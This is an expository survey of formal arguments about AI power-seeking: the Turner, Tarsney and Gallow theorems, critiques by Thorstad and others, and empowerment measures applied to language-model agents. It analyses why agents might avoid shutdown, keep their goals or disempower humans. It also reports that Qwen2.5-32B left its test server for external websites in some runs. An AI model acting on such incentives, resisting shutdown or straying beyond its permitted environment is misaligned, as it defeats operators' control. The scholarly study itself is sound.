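Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down. The others lead to places that may include recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to. All rewards are zero or more, and the agent collects the shutdown reward only once.

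If shutdown is optimal for some goal in the set, its single reward must outweigh everything the agent could collect by repeatedly returning to a recurrent state. Swapping the rewards of these two states reverses the agent's preference. For example, if shutdown gives 1 and the recurrent state gives 0.05 per visit for about ten discounted visits, the agent prefers 1 to about 0.5. After the swap, it can get about 10 from the recurrent state and only 0.05 from shutting down. The swap doesn't change the reward of any state from training, so the new goal also fits the training data.

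If n recurrent states allow this exchange, then by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, for each goal that leads the agent to choose shutdown, n goals lead it to avoid shutdown. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit, or 99% if n = 99. A state qualifies if the agent's discounted number of visits to it exceeds 1. With γ = 0.9, this includes any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in forever. With a higher γ, more distant states qualify, so n is larger.

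The assumption about rewards matters. If every state gave a reward of −1, then at γ = 0.9 the agent would lose 1 by shutting down and up to 10 by continuing, so shutdown would be optimal. Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but not when one option ends the series of rewards.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set. Under this assumption, training has no influence on the agent's goal in states it never visited. The uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems has a similar effect. Trained systems are useful because they generalise, so their goals in new situations are unlikely to be random relative to their goals in training. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the simplifications they would like later work to relax.

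Turner objected that this assumption makes poor predictions. He pointed to a network trained to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. Almost none of the reward functions compatible with its training would lead to this behaviour, because they can assign any rewards to the new mazes. Turner expected something like this behaviour because the training had reinforced both habits. He accepted that one can usually find a reward function that an agent's behaviour would maximise after seeing the behaviour, but he thought this didn't help to predict it.

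Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong and that the result was not about language models. She replied that the compatible set can reveal a tendency to seek power even when it cannot predict an agent's behavior in general, and that an agent with the habits Turner described would probably also have reasons to seek power. This is plausible, since an agent that has been switched off cannot pursue its goals. But the argument then depends on the agent's particular goals, and the figure of n/(n + 1) no longer supports it.

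### Turner's later view of the theorems

Turner has become one of the sharper critics of how people use his results. His main complaint, which he also makes in his note on Stavrianos's article, is that a trained system need not pursue the reward used to train it. Turner and Tadepalli's paper contains a similar note. Turner thinks the papers on optimal policies and retargetability both mistakenly treat reward as the agent's target, the first very strongly and the second less so. He later added disclaimers to the paper on optimal policies.

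In the exchange with Krakovna, he wrote that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers. He has also called the theory beautiful and said that the later paper isolates the mechanism behind the earlier results. He thinks it is informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce.

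Turner still expected capable agents with goals to seek power, but he argued that these theorems, with their assumptions about reward, do not give a good reason to expect it of trained systems. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines this gap between the theorems and trained systems from a philosophical perspective, as part of a critique of the argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity.

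## Whether options can be ranked by power without knowing the goal

Turner and colleagues' theorems compare two states only when one offers a copy of the other's options, so they leave many pairs unranked. In 2025 the philosopher Christian Tarsney asked whether a better definition of power could rank the remaining pairs by predicting which of two positions an agent will choose when we know nothing about its goals. He showed that several definitions do this for some pairs, but that no definition does it for every pair.

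### A random agent in a decision tree

Tarsney works with finite decision trees. Either the agent or chance picks the branch at each branching point, and every path ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. A plan gives each outcome some probability, and this list of probabilities is called a lottery. The lotteries available at a point are all those the agent can produce by following a plan from there, including plans that choose randomly between other plans.

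A utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws this function from a probability distribution and assumes only three things about it. The distribution is symmetric, so shuffling the utilities among the outcomes does not change the probabilities. It is regular, so every region of utility functions with nonzero volume has positive probability. It also gives probability zero to functions that assign every outcome the same utility, because an agent with such a function has, in effect, no goals. Tarsney does not assume that utilities are independent or uniform, since ignorance alone would not justify either.

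A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if, for any two positions, this random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

### Power as a wider range of lotteries

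Tarsney's simplest definition gives one position more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one restaurant serves soup and curry and another serves only soup. An agent that prefers curry goes to the first, and an agent that prefers soup is equally likely to choose either. If a random agent is equally likely to prefer either dish, and ties have probability zero, it goes to the first restaurant with probability 3/4. Tarsney proves that power in this sense is strictly convergent but not absolutely convergent.

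A more demanding definition requires the wider set of lotteries to extend beyond the narrower one in every direction. Suppose that in one position a cook picks one of three dishes at random, and in a second the agent can shift ten percentage points of probability from any dish to any other. Every agent that prefers some dishes to others gains from the second position, so the ranking is absolutely convergent. An agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the dishes expects 0.5 in the first position and 0.6 in the second. To reach the second, it would accept a risk of up to 1/6 of getting its least favourite dish.

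These elementary results cover some familiar claims about what agents will want. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available. If an agent can get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does. Free information also never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Both arguments are idealised. For example, doing nothing while alive may not have the same consequences as being dead.

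Real options seldom include one another in this way, because most of them close off something. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues look for copies. This method applies to more choices but gives a weaker conclusion. For example, suppose going up gives soup, curry and salad with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping soup and curry turns the upper lottery into one of the two lower ones, so going down counts as more powerful. But every agent that prefers soup to curry goes up and every agent that prefers curry goes down, so going up and going down are equally likely. Strict convergence returns if the relabelled set lies wholly inside the larger one, without touching its boundary.

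### A pair of positions that no definition can rank

Tarsney's negative result concerns the power to rule something out and the power to make something more likely. Suppose a caterer will serve one of four meals. With a veto card, the agent rules out one meal, and the caterer picks from the other three with equal probability. With a boost card, the agent raises one meal's chance to 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each card when the agent uses it as well as possible.

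| Utilities of the four meals | Veto card | Boost card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The veto card is better exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest together. If the four utilities are independent and uniform, each card is better half the time.

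Suppose the utilities follow the pattern of the last row with probability 0.99, with each meal equally likely to be the favourite, and are otherwise independent and uniform. This distribution meets all three of Tarsney's conditions, and the random agent takes the boost card with probability 0.995. If the first row's pattern replaces the last row's, the agent takes the veto card with probability 0.995. Ranking either card higher therefore fails under one of the two distributions. Ranking them equal also fails, because the agent would then have to be equally likely to choose either card under every distribution.

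Tarsney considers a natural numerical measure of power, the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. Both cards score about 0.646, so they have equal power on this measure. That prediction is correct for independent uniform utilities but bad for the two lopsided distributions. An average of best values, as in POWER, can distinguish the cards, but only after someone has chosen a distribution.

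We can predict the agent's choice without knowing which meal it likes, as long as we know whether it would be happy with most of them or with hardly any. Tarsney describes an easy-to-please agent, which mainly wants protection from a few bad outcomes, and a hard-to-please one, which wants to make a few good outcomes more likely. If an agent's utilities cluster tightly with a few outliers, it wants influence over the outliers. If they divide into a good half and a bad half, it mostly wants an outcome from the good half and cares little which one.

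A symmetric prior therefore represents ignorance about which outcomes an agent prefers, but gives no information about the pattern of its preferences. Turner and colleagues' rule has the same limitation. All four goals in the orbit of the first row favour the veto card and all four in the orbit of the last row favour the boost card, so neither card has a majority in every orbit.

### Why near-absolute power is an exception

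Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The lotteries it makes available include those of all other options, so no agent that maximises expected utility can do better with any of them, whatever its preferences. Tarsney accepts that nobody is likely to have such power, but argues that an agent would find nearly absolute power almost as attractive.

A third card gives the agent's chosen meal a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. For an agent that likes only one meal, this card is worth 0.97 and the boost card 0.5. For an agent that dislikes only one, it is worth 0.99 and the veto card 1, so that agent still chooses the veto. A prediction that agents will choose the third card can therefore fail if most of them dislike only one meal. But no agent can lose more than 0.03 by taking the third card, and many gain far more.

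Drawing the third card carries no risk, but a real attempt to gain power may fail. If an attempt has a 0.8 probability of success, and success gives a utility of 0.97 while failure gives 0, its expected utility is about 0.78. An agent that could expect 0.9 without trying would not make the attempt, but one that could expect only 0.3 would. Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world where many others can resist them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly concludes that the classic arguments for catastrophic risk from AI rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many routes, and that without it the trade-offs become substantially more complex.

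An agent can seek power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and would all give way to anyone who asked for a particular topping, each has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer, but he does not prove when this leads one agent to disempower another.

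### Gallow's random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, draws goals at random under stronger assumptions. His *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) tests a list of goals that Nick Bostrom had said most intelligent agents would pursue as means to their ends: survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and asks which acts her desires are likely to favour if we know nothing about those desires. To count as convergent, an act only has to be one she chooses from n options with probability above 1/n.

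For each way the world might turn out, Gallow randomly draws a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The draws are independent and have the same average, and a result above that average is as likely as one equally far below it. This symmetry fills the gap that Tarsney leaves open, because it makes easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents equally common. If Sia's desires concern only the meal, she is equally likely to want the veto card and the boost card.

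Gallow also treats the choices that lead to a world as part of that world, since a real agent may care how it got somewhere. Soup at the first restaurant is then a different outcome from soup at the second, so neither restaurant's lotteries can include the other's. If the three possible dinners have the same distribution of desirability, Sia chooses the restaurant with two dishes with probability 2/3 instead of 3/4. Tarsney grants that no goal is absolutely convergent if an agent may have strong feelings about its own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. But he sees no clear threat to weak or strict convergence, since someone who doesn't know the agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it.

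Gallow first proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. He then finds three biases, which appear when there are more than two acts or when her choices come in sequence.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome is as desirable as the one world it leads to, while a gamble's desirability is an average over several worlds, which tends to stay near the middle and so is less often the best. Suppose desirability follows the same bell curve in every world and Sia can choose one certain act or either of two fifty-fifty gambles. She picks the certain act with probability 0.37 and each gamble with probability 0.32. The certain act is also the most likely to be the worst of the three. This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list, because an agent that improves its own thinking cannot easily predict what it will do afterwards.

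Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can choose between a and b with her present desires, or change her desires so that she will choose a. Changing is best only if the world in which she changes and gets a is the best of the three possible worlds. If the desirability of each world has the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions, but not all. One exception is a case where Sia wants a button pressed as often as possible, and pressing it changes what she wants. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's result, which is only that keeping them is more often the best choice by the agent's present desires.

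The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. If Sia can take prize a today or wait for b, c, d or e on later days, four of her five plans begin by waiting, so she waits with probability 4/5 when all the prizes have the same distribution. The orbit theorems describe this bias. Gallow derives it both for an agent that picks a complete plan and sticks to it and for one that predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards.

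### Why Gallow does not count this as power-seeking

A bias towards options that leave more future choices can favour risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 risk of death and then face the same choice again if she survives. With at most ten rounds there are eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option at once. An agent equally likely to follow any plan would pull the trigger in the first round with probability 10/11. But gambles also leave more to chance, so a bias against leaving things to chance would favour the safe option. When a commenter raised such a conflict between the two biases, Gallow said that he did not know which would be stronger.

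Gallow also rejects the definitions of power that make the thesis easy to prove. An agent would trivially benefit from being able to pursue its ends without sacrifice, but it would also benefit from free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will seek those. If power means having more options, more power is not always better, because choosing among more options takes more thought and having them may provoke envy. Killing off humanity might even leave Sia with fewer later choices, since other agents force decisions on her. An act can also become more likely while remaining improbable, just as people asked to name a number up to a billion favour round ones but are still unlikely to pick any particular one.

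Gallow's result that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts shows that random desires alone do not make an agent seek resources, but not that agents with random desires rarely seek them. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one, most plans may begin with the same step, such as acquiring money. Whether they do depends on the decision, and Gallow does not claim to know which decisions a superintelligence would face.

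Gallow's independence assumption is the weakest part of the model, because agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. As with POWER, options that the agent values alike count as one. If Sia likes the prizes b, c, d and e equally, and likes a independently of them, she prefers waiting with probability 1/2 instead of 4/5. Gallow replied to his critics that the distribution was the natural place to object, and asked which one they would use instead. Tarsney's proof shows why no distribution is a neutral choice.

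### From what would help to what an agent will do

Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with most goals. Gallow rejects this inference, since being a billionaire would help him and he still isn't trying to become one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims as Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He adds a third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue some of these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI need this third claim, and Thorstad does not think anyone has established it.

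His main example is that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Tarsney's framework has room for this, because the utility function covers everything an agent cares about, scruples included. Having the money honestly and having it as a robber are different outcomes, and the robbery leads only to the second. The robber's lotteries therefore do not include the honest man's, and the theorem about inclusion does not apply. So the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is sound when an agent can gain power without giving up any of its other lotteries. (Even Goal Realization needs care. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal.)

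Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' model, the first of which he calls premise shifting. The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, but an agent's resistance to shutdown matters most to the risk argument if the agent is already trying to disempower people. An agent that seeks POWER only wants to be well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales. The best reply is that the theorems do not presuppose a hostile goal, so an agent that wants to save the whales might also resist being switched off. This would put it in conflict with its operators, but that falls well short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

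The second objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state could stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Suppose the agent could settle in any of 100 Dreamland states or three rooms outside, and only one of these places gives a reward. Dreamland is the best choice for 100 of the 103 possible goals, so if we trust the count, designers can neutralise an agent by offering it Dreamland. We could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much alike, but then we would no longer be counting every state equally, which is the assumption that made a single shutdown state look unattractive.

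This is a strong objection to counting states, but Tarsney's argument about survival does not depend on counting them. For an agent whose goals concern the outside world, every dream is the same outcome as shutdown, and staying active adds lotteries that neither offers. The argument works only if the agent's goals concern the outside world, which a symmetric prior does not guarantee. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* states this condition explicitly, requiring that some part of the system's motivation be focused on causing outcomes in the world.

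Thorstad's third objection is again that counting shuffled goals does not predict what an agent will do. If a man wants to help an old lady across the street, it is not just luck that he doesn't have the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her means that most shuffles of his preferences would have him commit a crime, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent, even with imperfect moral learning and training data, would reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

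The objection to the count is sound, but it does not show that training will produce good values, and Thorstad offers only thin evidence that it will. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer in conversation, but not that a system with great power would act on it.

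Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or nearly so, and he leaves open that they might predictably dislike seeking power. His positive results hold for any agent that maximises expected utility and can widen its range of lotteries without giving anything up. When gaining power involves harm and risk, an agent that expects a value of 0.3 without power and 0.97 with it will refuse power only if it counts that harm and risk as a loss of at least 0.67. How heavily an agent counts harm to others depends on its goals, and can't be derived from a prior that treats all outcomes alike.

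## Empowerment, a measure of influence that names no goal

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. It uses neither utilities nor a prior over goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a general substitute for utility functions that designers write for one task at a time. They looked for a single quantity behind cases such as sugar around a bacterium, status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account, all of which give an agent more options. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

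### Mutual information and channel capacity

The definition comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study messages sent over noisy channels. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a result before one sees it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) · log₂ p(s)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely results has 2 bits. A toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits.

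Now suppose that button a always lights a red lamp and button b a green one. The mutual information between the button and the lamp is the amount by which knowing the button reduces uncertainty about the lamp:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

If the agent presses each button half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it presses a three times out of four, it is 0.81 bits, and if it always presses a, it is 0, because the lamp is then already predictable. The channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the buttons can produce, which here is 1 bit. It depends only on how the buttons affect the lamps, not on how often anyone presses them.

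Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define the n-step empowerment of a state as the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to its sensor reading after the last of them:

empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

The maximum runs over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, and S is the final reading.

If an agent can go to any of four rooms, arrives with certainty and can tell them apart, H(S | A) is 0. H(S) is highest when the rooms are equally likely, so the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Extra doors into the same rooms would not increase it. In any deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

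Randomness in what the buttons do lowers empowerment. Suppose each button lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time. If the agent presses both buttons equally often, H(S) is still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain once the button is known, so the empowerment is about 0.53 bits. At a 50% error rate it is 0. At 100% it is 1 bit again, because the agent can reliably light either lamp by pressing the other lamp's button.

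The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment and does not describe how the agent behaves. An agent among the four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment even if it sits still, so empowerment measures the agent's situation, as POWER does. An agent that seeks empowerment needs a separate rule for choosing actions. Usually, it predicts which states each action may lead to, calculates their empowerment and takes the action with the highest average.

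### Calculating the maximum

Where chance plays a part, the standard method for finding the best distribution is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. It works as follows:

1. Give every action sequence the same weight.
2. For each sequence a, calculate how far its results differ from the average results under the current weights: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) · log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)].
3. Multiply the weight of each sequence by 2^d(a), then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
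4. Estimate the capacity as the weighted average of d, and repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose an agent can go left, go right, or flip a coin to choose. Left and right each have d = 1, and the coin has d = 0 because its results match the average. The weights on left and right therefore double in each round before rescaling.

| Round | Left | Right | Coin | Estimate (bits) |
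| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |

The estimate approaches 1 bit as the coin's weight goes to zero. The starting weights must all be positive, because a weight of zero stays zero when multiplied.

The algorithm has to go through every action sequence. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and 9,765,625 of ten steps. One shortcut keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends those.

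In 2015 Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende proposed variational techniques for large, continuous problems. Such techniques replace a quantity that is hard to calculate with a bound that is easier to improve. Mutual information also equals H(A) − H(A | S), the uncertainty about the action that the result removes. The second term requires the true probability of each action given the result, which is rarely available. If a model q guesses the action from the result instead, then

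I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a | s)]

where E is the average over actions and their results. The two sides are equal when q is exactly right. For the lamps with a 10% error, a model that gives the matching button a probability of 0.9 recovers the full 0.53 bits, while one that gives it 0.7 yields only 0.36. One can train q to guess better and adjust the action distribution to raise the bound, using sampled experience instead of a full list of sequences. The drawback is that a low estimate may come from a poorly trained model and not from a lack of influence.

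Continuous problems also need an assumption about noise. If an agent could set a real number exactly and read it back exactly, it could store unlimited information in the digits, and its empowerment would be infinite.

### Mazes, boxes and pendulums

In the first experiments of Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on a square grid could step in four directions or stay put, and it sensed its own position. On an open grid it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. In a 10-by-10 maze, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits (11 to 46 reachable cells). Cells with high empowerment tended to be closer, on average, to the rest of the maze, although empowerment was calculated over only a few steps.

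If an agent can be on any of n squares next, its one-step empowerment is log₂ n. One-step empowerment therefore ranks junctions, corridors and dead ends in the same order as Harris's maps of POWER do for short-sighted agents.

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the open grid. They varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could sense it. The table gives five-step empowerment in bits across the grid.

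| | Box that cannot move | Box that the agent can push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box blocks a few cells, so empowerment drops slightly near it. A box that the agent can push and sense raises empowerment nearby, because the agent can reach the same final position with the box in different places. The measure needs no added bonus for boxes or penalty for death. If all actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten the agent, empowerment after death is 0.

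The best-known control experiment uses a pendulum with a motor. Salge and colleagues describe a controller that tried five accelerations at each step and chose the one that led to the highest expected empowerment. The pendulum swung up and came to rest upright, though nobody had set that goal. On the way it passed through states with less empowerment than earlier ones, because a moving pendulum cannot stay where it is. The same rule may leave an agent in a maze stuck on the cell with the most empowerment nearby, even if a cell further away has more, because the agent is able to stay still.

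Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, replaced the computationally intensive repeated sampling with formulas for bell-shaped distributions. They designed the method for robots with many joints but tested it only on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics. They also found that empowerment was highest when the pendulum was upright and motionless.

These successes partly reflect the choice of tasks. Balancing upright is both the usual goal for a pendulum and a state from which the motor can produce many different movements. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal state that has little of it. For example, maximising empowerment would not help an agent whose goal is to stop at the end of a dead-end corridor.

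### Where the choices come back in

Empowerment names no goal, but it still weights outcomes by treating every distinguishable result alike, however much it matters. A dial that selects one of 1,024 recognisably different patterns of static gives 10 bits of empowerment, while a choice between prison and freedom gives 1.

Whether two outcomes are distinguishable depends on the agent's sensors. *Empowerment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of turning a page with the left or right hand, which an agent can tell apart if it feels its hands but not if it sees only the page. The paper measures influence at the agent's own sensors and ignores effects that only an outsider could detect, such as the firing of a particular neuron that a surgeon might see. This has the advantage over a freely chosen prior of basing the measure on facts about the agent, but the person doing the calculation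 still has to decide which readings count as the same.

In the vault example, the sensor's level of detail determines whether the bedroom or the passage to the vault has higher empowerment. With a long enough horizon, the agent can end up in two places from the bedroom, so its empowerment there is 1 bit. In the passage, its empowerment is 0 bits if the sensor reports only which room the agent is in, and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if the sensor distinguishes three corners. The finer description also reversed the order under POWER.

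Rounding can have the same effect. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 at a time along a uniform line, with positions rounded to whole numbers. From 1.0, it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has no apparent influence. From 1.5, it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment.

Empowerment also depends on the choice of horizon n. A box too far away to reach in n steps adds nothing to the score. If n is very large, an agent in a 100-cell maze can reach every cell from every other, so all cells score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Scores also become equal if a sensor records every past action, since each sequence then leads to a different reading. POWER levelled out in the same way when states included a complete record of the buttons pressed. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings with unlimited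 knowledge and power find no situation better than another.

For the pendulum, the length of a time step and the strength of the motor also matter. In the approximation that Salge and colleagues use, an independent channel with gain g and power P carries ½ · log₂(1 + gP) bits, and the agent divides its limited power among the channels to carry the most bits in total. Suppose one state offers a single channel with a gain of 4, and another offers two channels with a gain of 2 each. With a total power of 0.25, the first state has 0.5 bits and the second 0.32. With a power of 4, they have 2.04 and 2.32, so the order reverses. Similarly, the pendulum swung upright with a weak motor but could remain hanging at the bottom with a stronger one.

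Klyubin and colleagues also assumed open-loop action, in which the agent fixes all n actions in advance. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and the agent may then turn it over. If the agent must decide before the toss whether to turn the coin, the final face is still random, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can look at the coin first, it can choose the final face, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

Philippe Capdepuy extended the definition to such closed-loop agents by using directed information, which adds up the influence of the actions so far on each new observation, given the earlier observations. In the coin game, the first observation contributes 0 bits and the second contributes 1. Salge and colleagues hypothesized that feedback makes little difference in most scenarios, but in the coin game it accounts for the entire score.

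### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon and ignores the discount rate. In an appendix, they describe small environments in which they think empowerment misjudges an agent's control.

In the first, empowerment depends on whether n is even. One example is a hub with two side rooms, where the agent must alternate between the hub and a side room. Starting from the hub, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so empowerment is 1 bit, but it is always in the hub after an even number, so empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore has no limit as the horizon grows. With independent uniform rewards, the hub's POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because POWER averages reward over the whole path.

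The other example compares two states that have the same empowerment for every n, although one allows more control. Suppose an agent first enters one of two black rooms and then one of two red rooms, where it stays. In the first building, each black room leads only to the red room on the same side. In the second, the agent can enter either red room from either black one. In both buildings, the agent can be in either of two rooms after any number of steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But if there are rewards in the left black room and the right red room, the agent can collect both only in the second building.

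With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. Turner and colleagues prove that the second kind of state has at least as much POWER as the first for most reward distributions, and strictly more whenever rewards are independent and identically distributed and γ is between 0 and 1.

They concede that empowerment could handle these cases if it measured influence on the whole path instead of the last state. By that measure, the first building allows two paths, or 1 bit, and the second allows four, or 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted in 2005 that a sequence of readings could replace the final one. The examples are therefore decisive against the usual n-step version but not against the general idea. The complaint that the horizon is arbitrary is also weaker than it seems, since POWER also requires choosing a discount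 rate and a distribution over goals.

### Influence on others and from the environment

When several agents share an environment, each one's actions affect what the others sense. Salge and colleagues summarise work by Capdepuy in which every agent maximised its own empowerment. In some situations one agent could gain only at another's expense, while in others selfish behaviour left all of them with high empowerment. In one simulation the agents sensed only how many others were nearby in each direction. They evolved to form structured groups, because they had nothing to influence in empty space and no room to move in a crowd.

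An agent can also influence someone else's empowerment. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with games in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary, and others in which an agent that raised a human's empowerment behaved helpfully.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, consider influence in the opposite direction. They define plasticity as the degree to which an agent's observations can shape its actions. In their model the agent turns past observations into actions and the environment turns past actions into observations, so swapping actions and observations swaps the roles of agent and environment. An agent's plasticity is therefore its environment's empowerment over it.

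Abel and colleagues extend a conservation law for directed information to arbitrary stretches of time. Under this law, the total information that actions and observations share is the sum of what flows from actions to observations and what flows back. For example, if a lamp turns red or green at random and the agent always presses the matching button, all of the shared information flows from the lamp to the agent. If the agent presses at random and the lamp follows, all of it flows from the agent to the lamp. For a given total, more flow in one direction means less in the other, and Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both.

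### Estimates for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, apply the idea to agents in which a language model reads text and chooses actions such as clicks and commands. They drop the maximum from the definition. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that the agent's actual choices carry about the state a random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visits. It measures an agent in its environment rather than the situation alone. Someone who always presses button a has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, even though the empowerment with those buttons is 1 bit.

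The same is true of an agent that always takes the best action. If it always makes the same choice in a given state, that choice carries no information beyond the state. Song and colleagues gave their agents a range of tasks to bring out varied behaviour. Their formula uses no rewards, but the score still depends on the goals in the agents' task instructions.

Their method, EELMA, trains neural networks to distinguish the real later observation from observations from other runs. The networks do this once with the agent's action as an input and once without it, and the difference between their scores gives the estimate. EELMA also converts text into numerical representations, which helps because one state can have many descriptions. When Song and colleagues reworded the observations in a text gridworld, a simple counting method had an error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 bits for EELMA.

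In the gridworld, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits and lowered average reward. Adding boxes to the gridworld, or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, lowered effective empowerment relative to the maximum that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm found, so the agents were using a smaller share of the influence available to them.

Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, effective empowerment rose with reward in three of the four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. It had no relationship with reward in the shopping domain, perhaps because the tasks there required reasoning about prices more than moving around the site. Across all domains together, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for simple measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

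One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had fairly high empowerment on the Reddit tasks despite performing poorly. In 40% of its runs, it left the test server for external websites, such as the real Reddit, where it could reach many states that were useless for the task.

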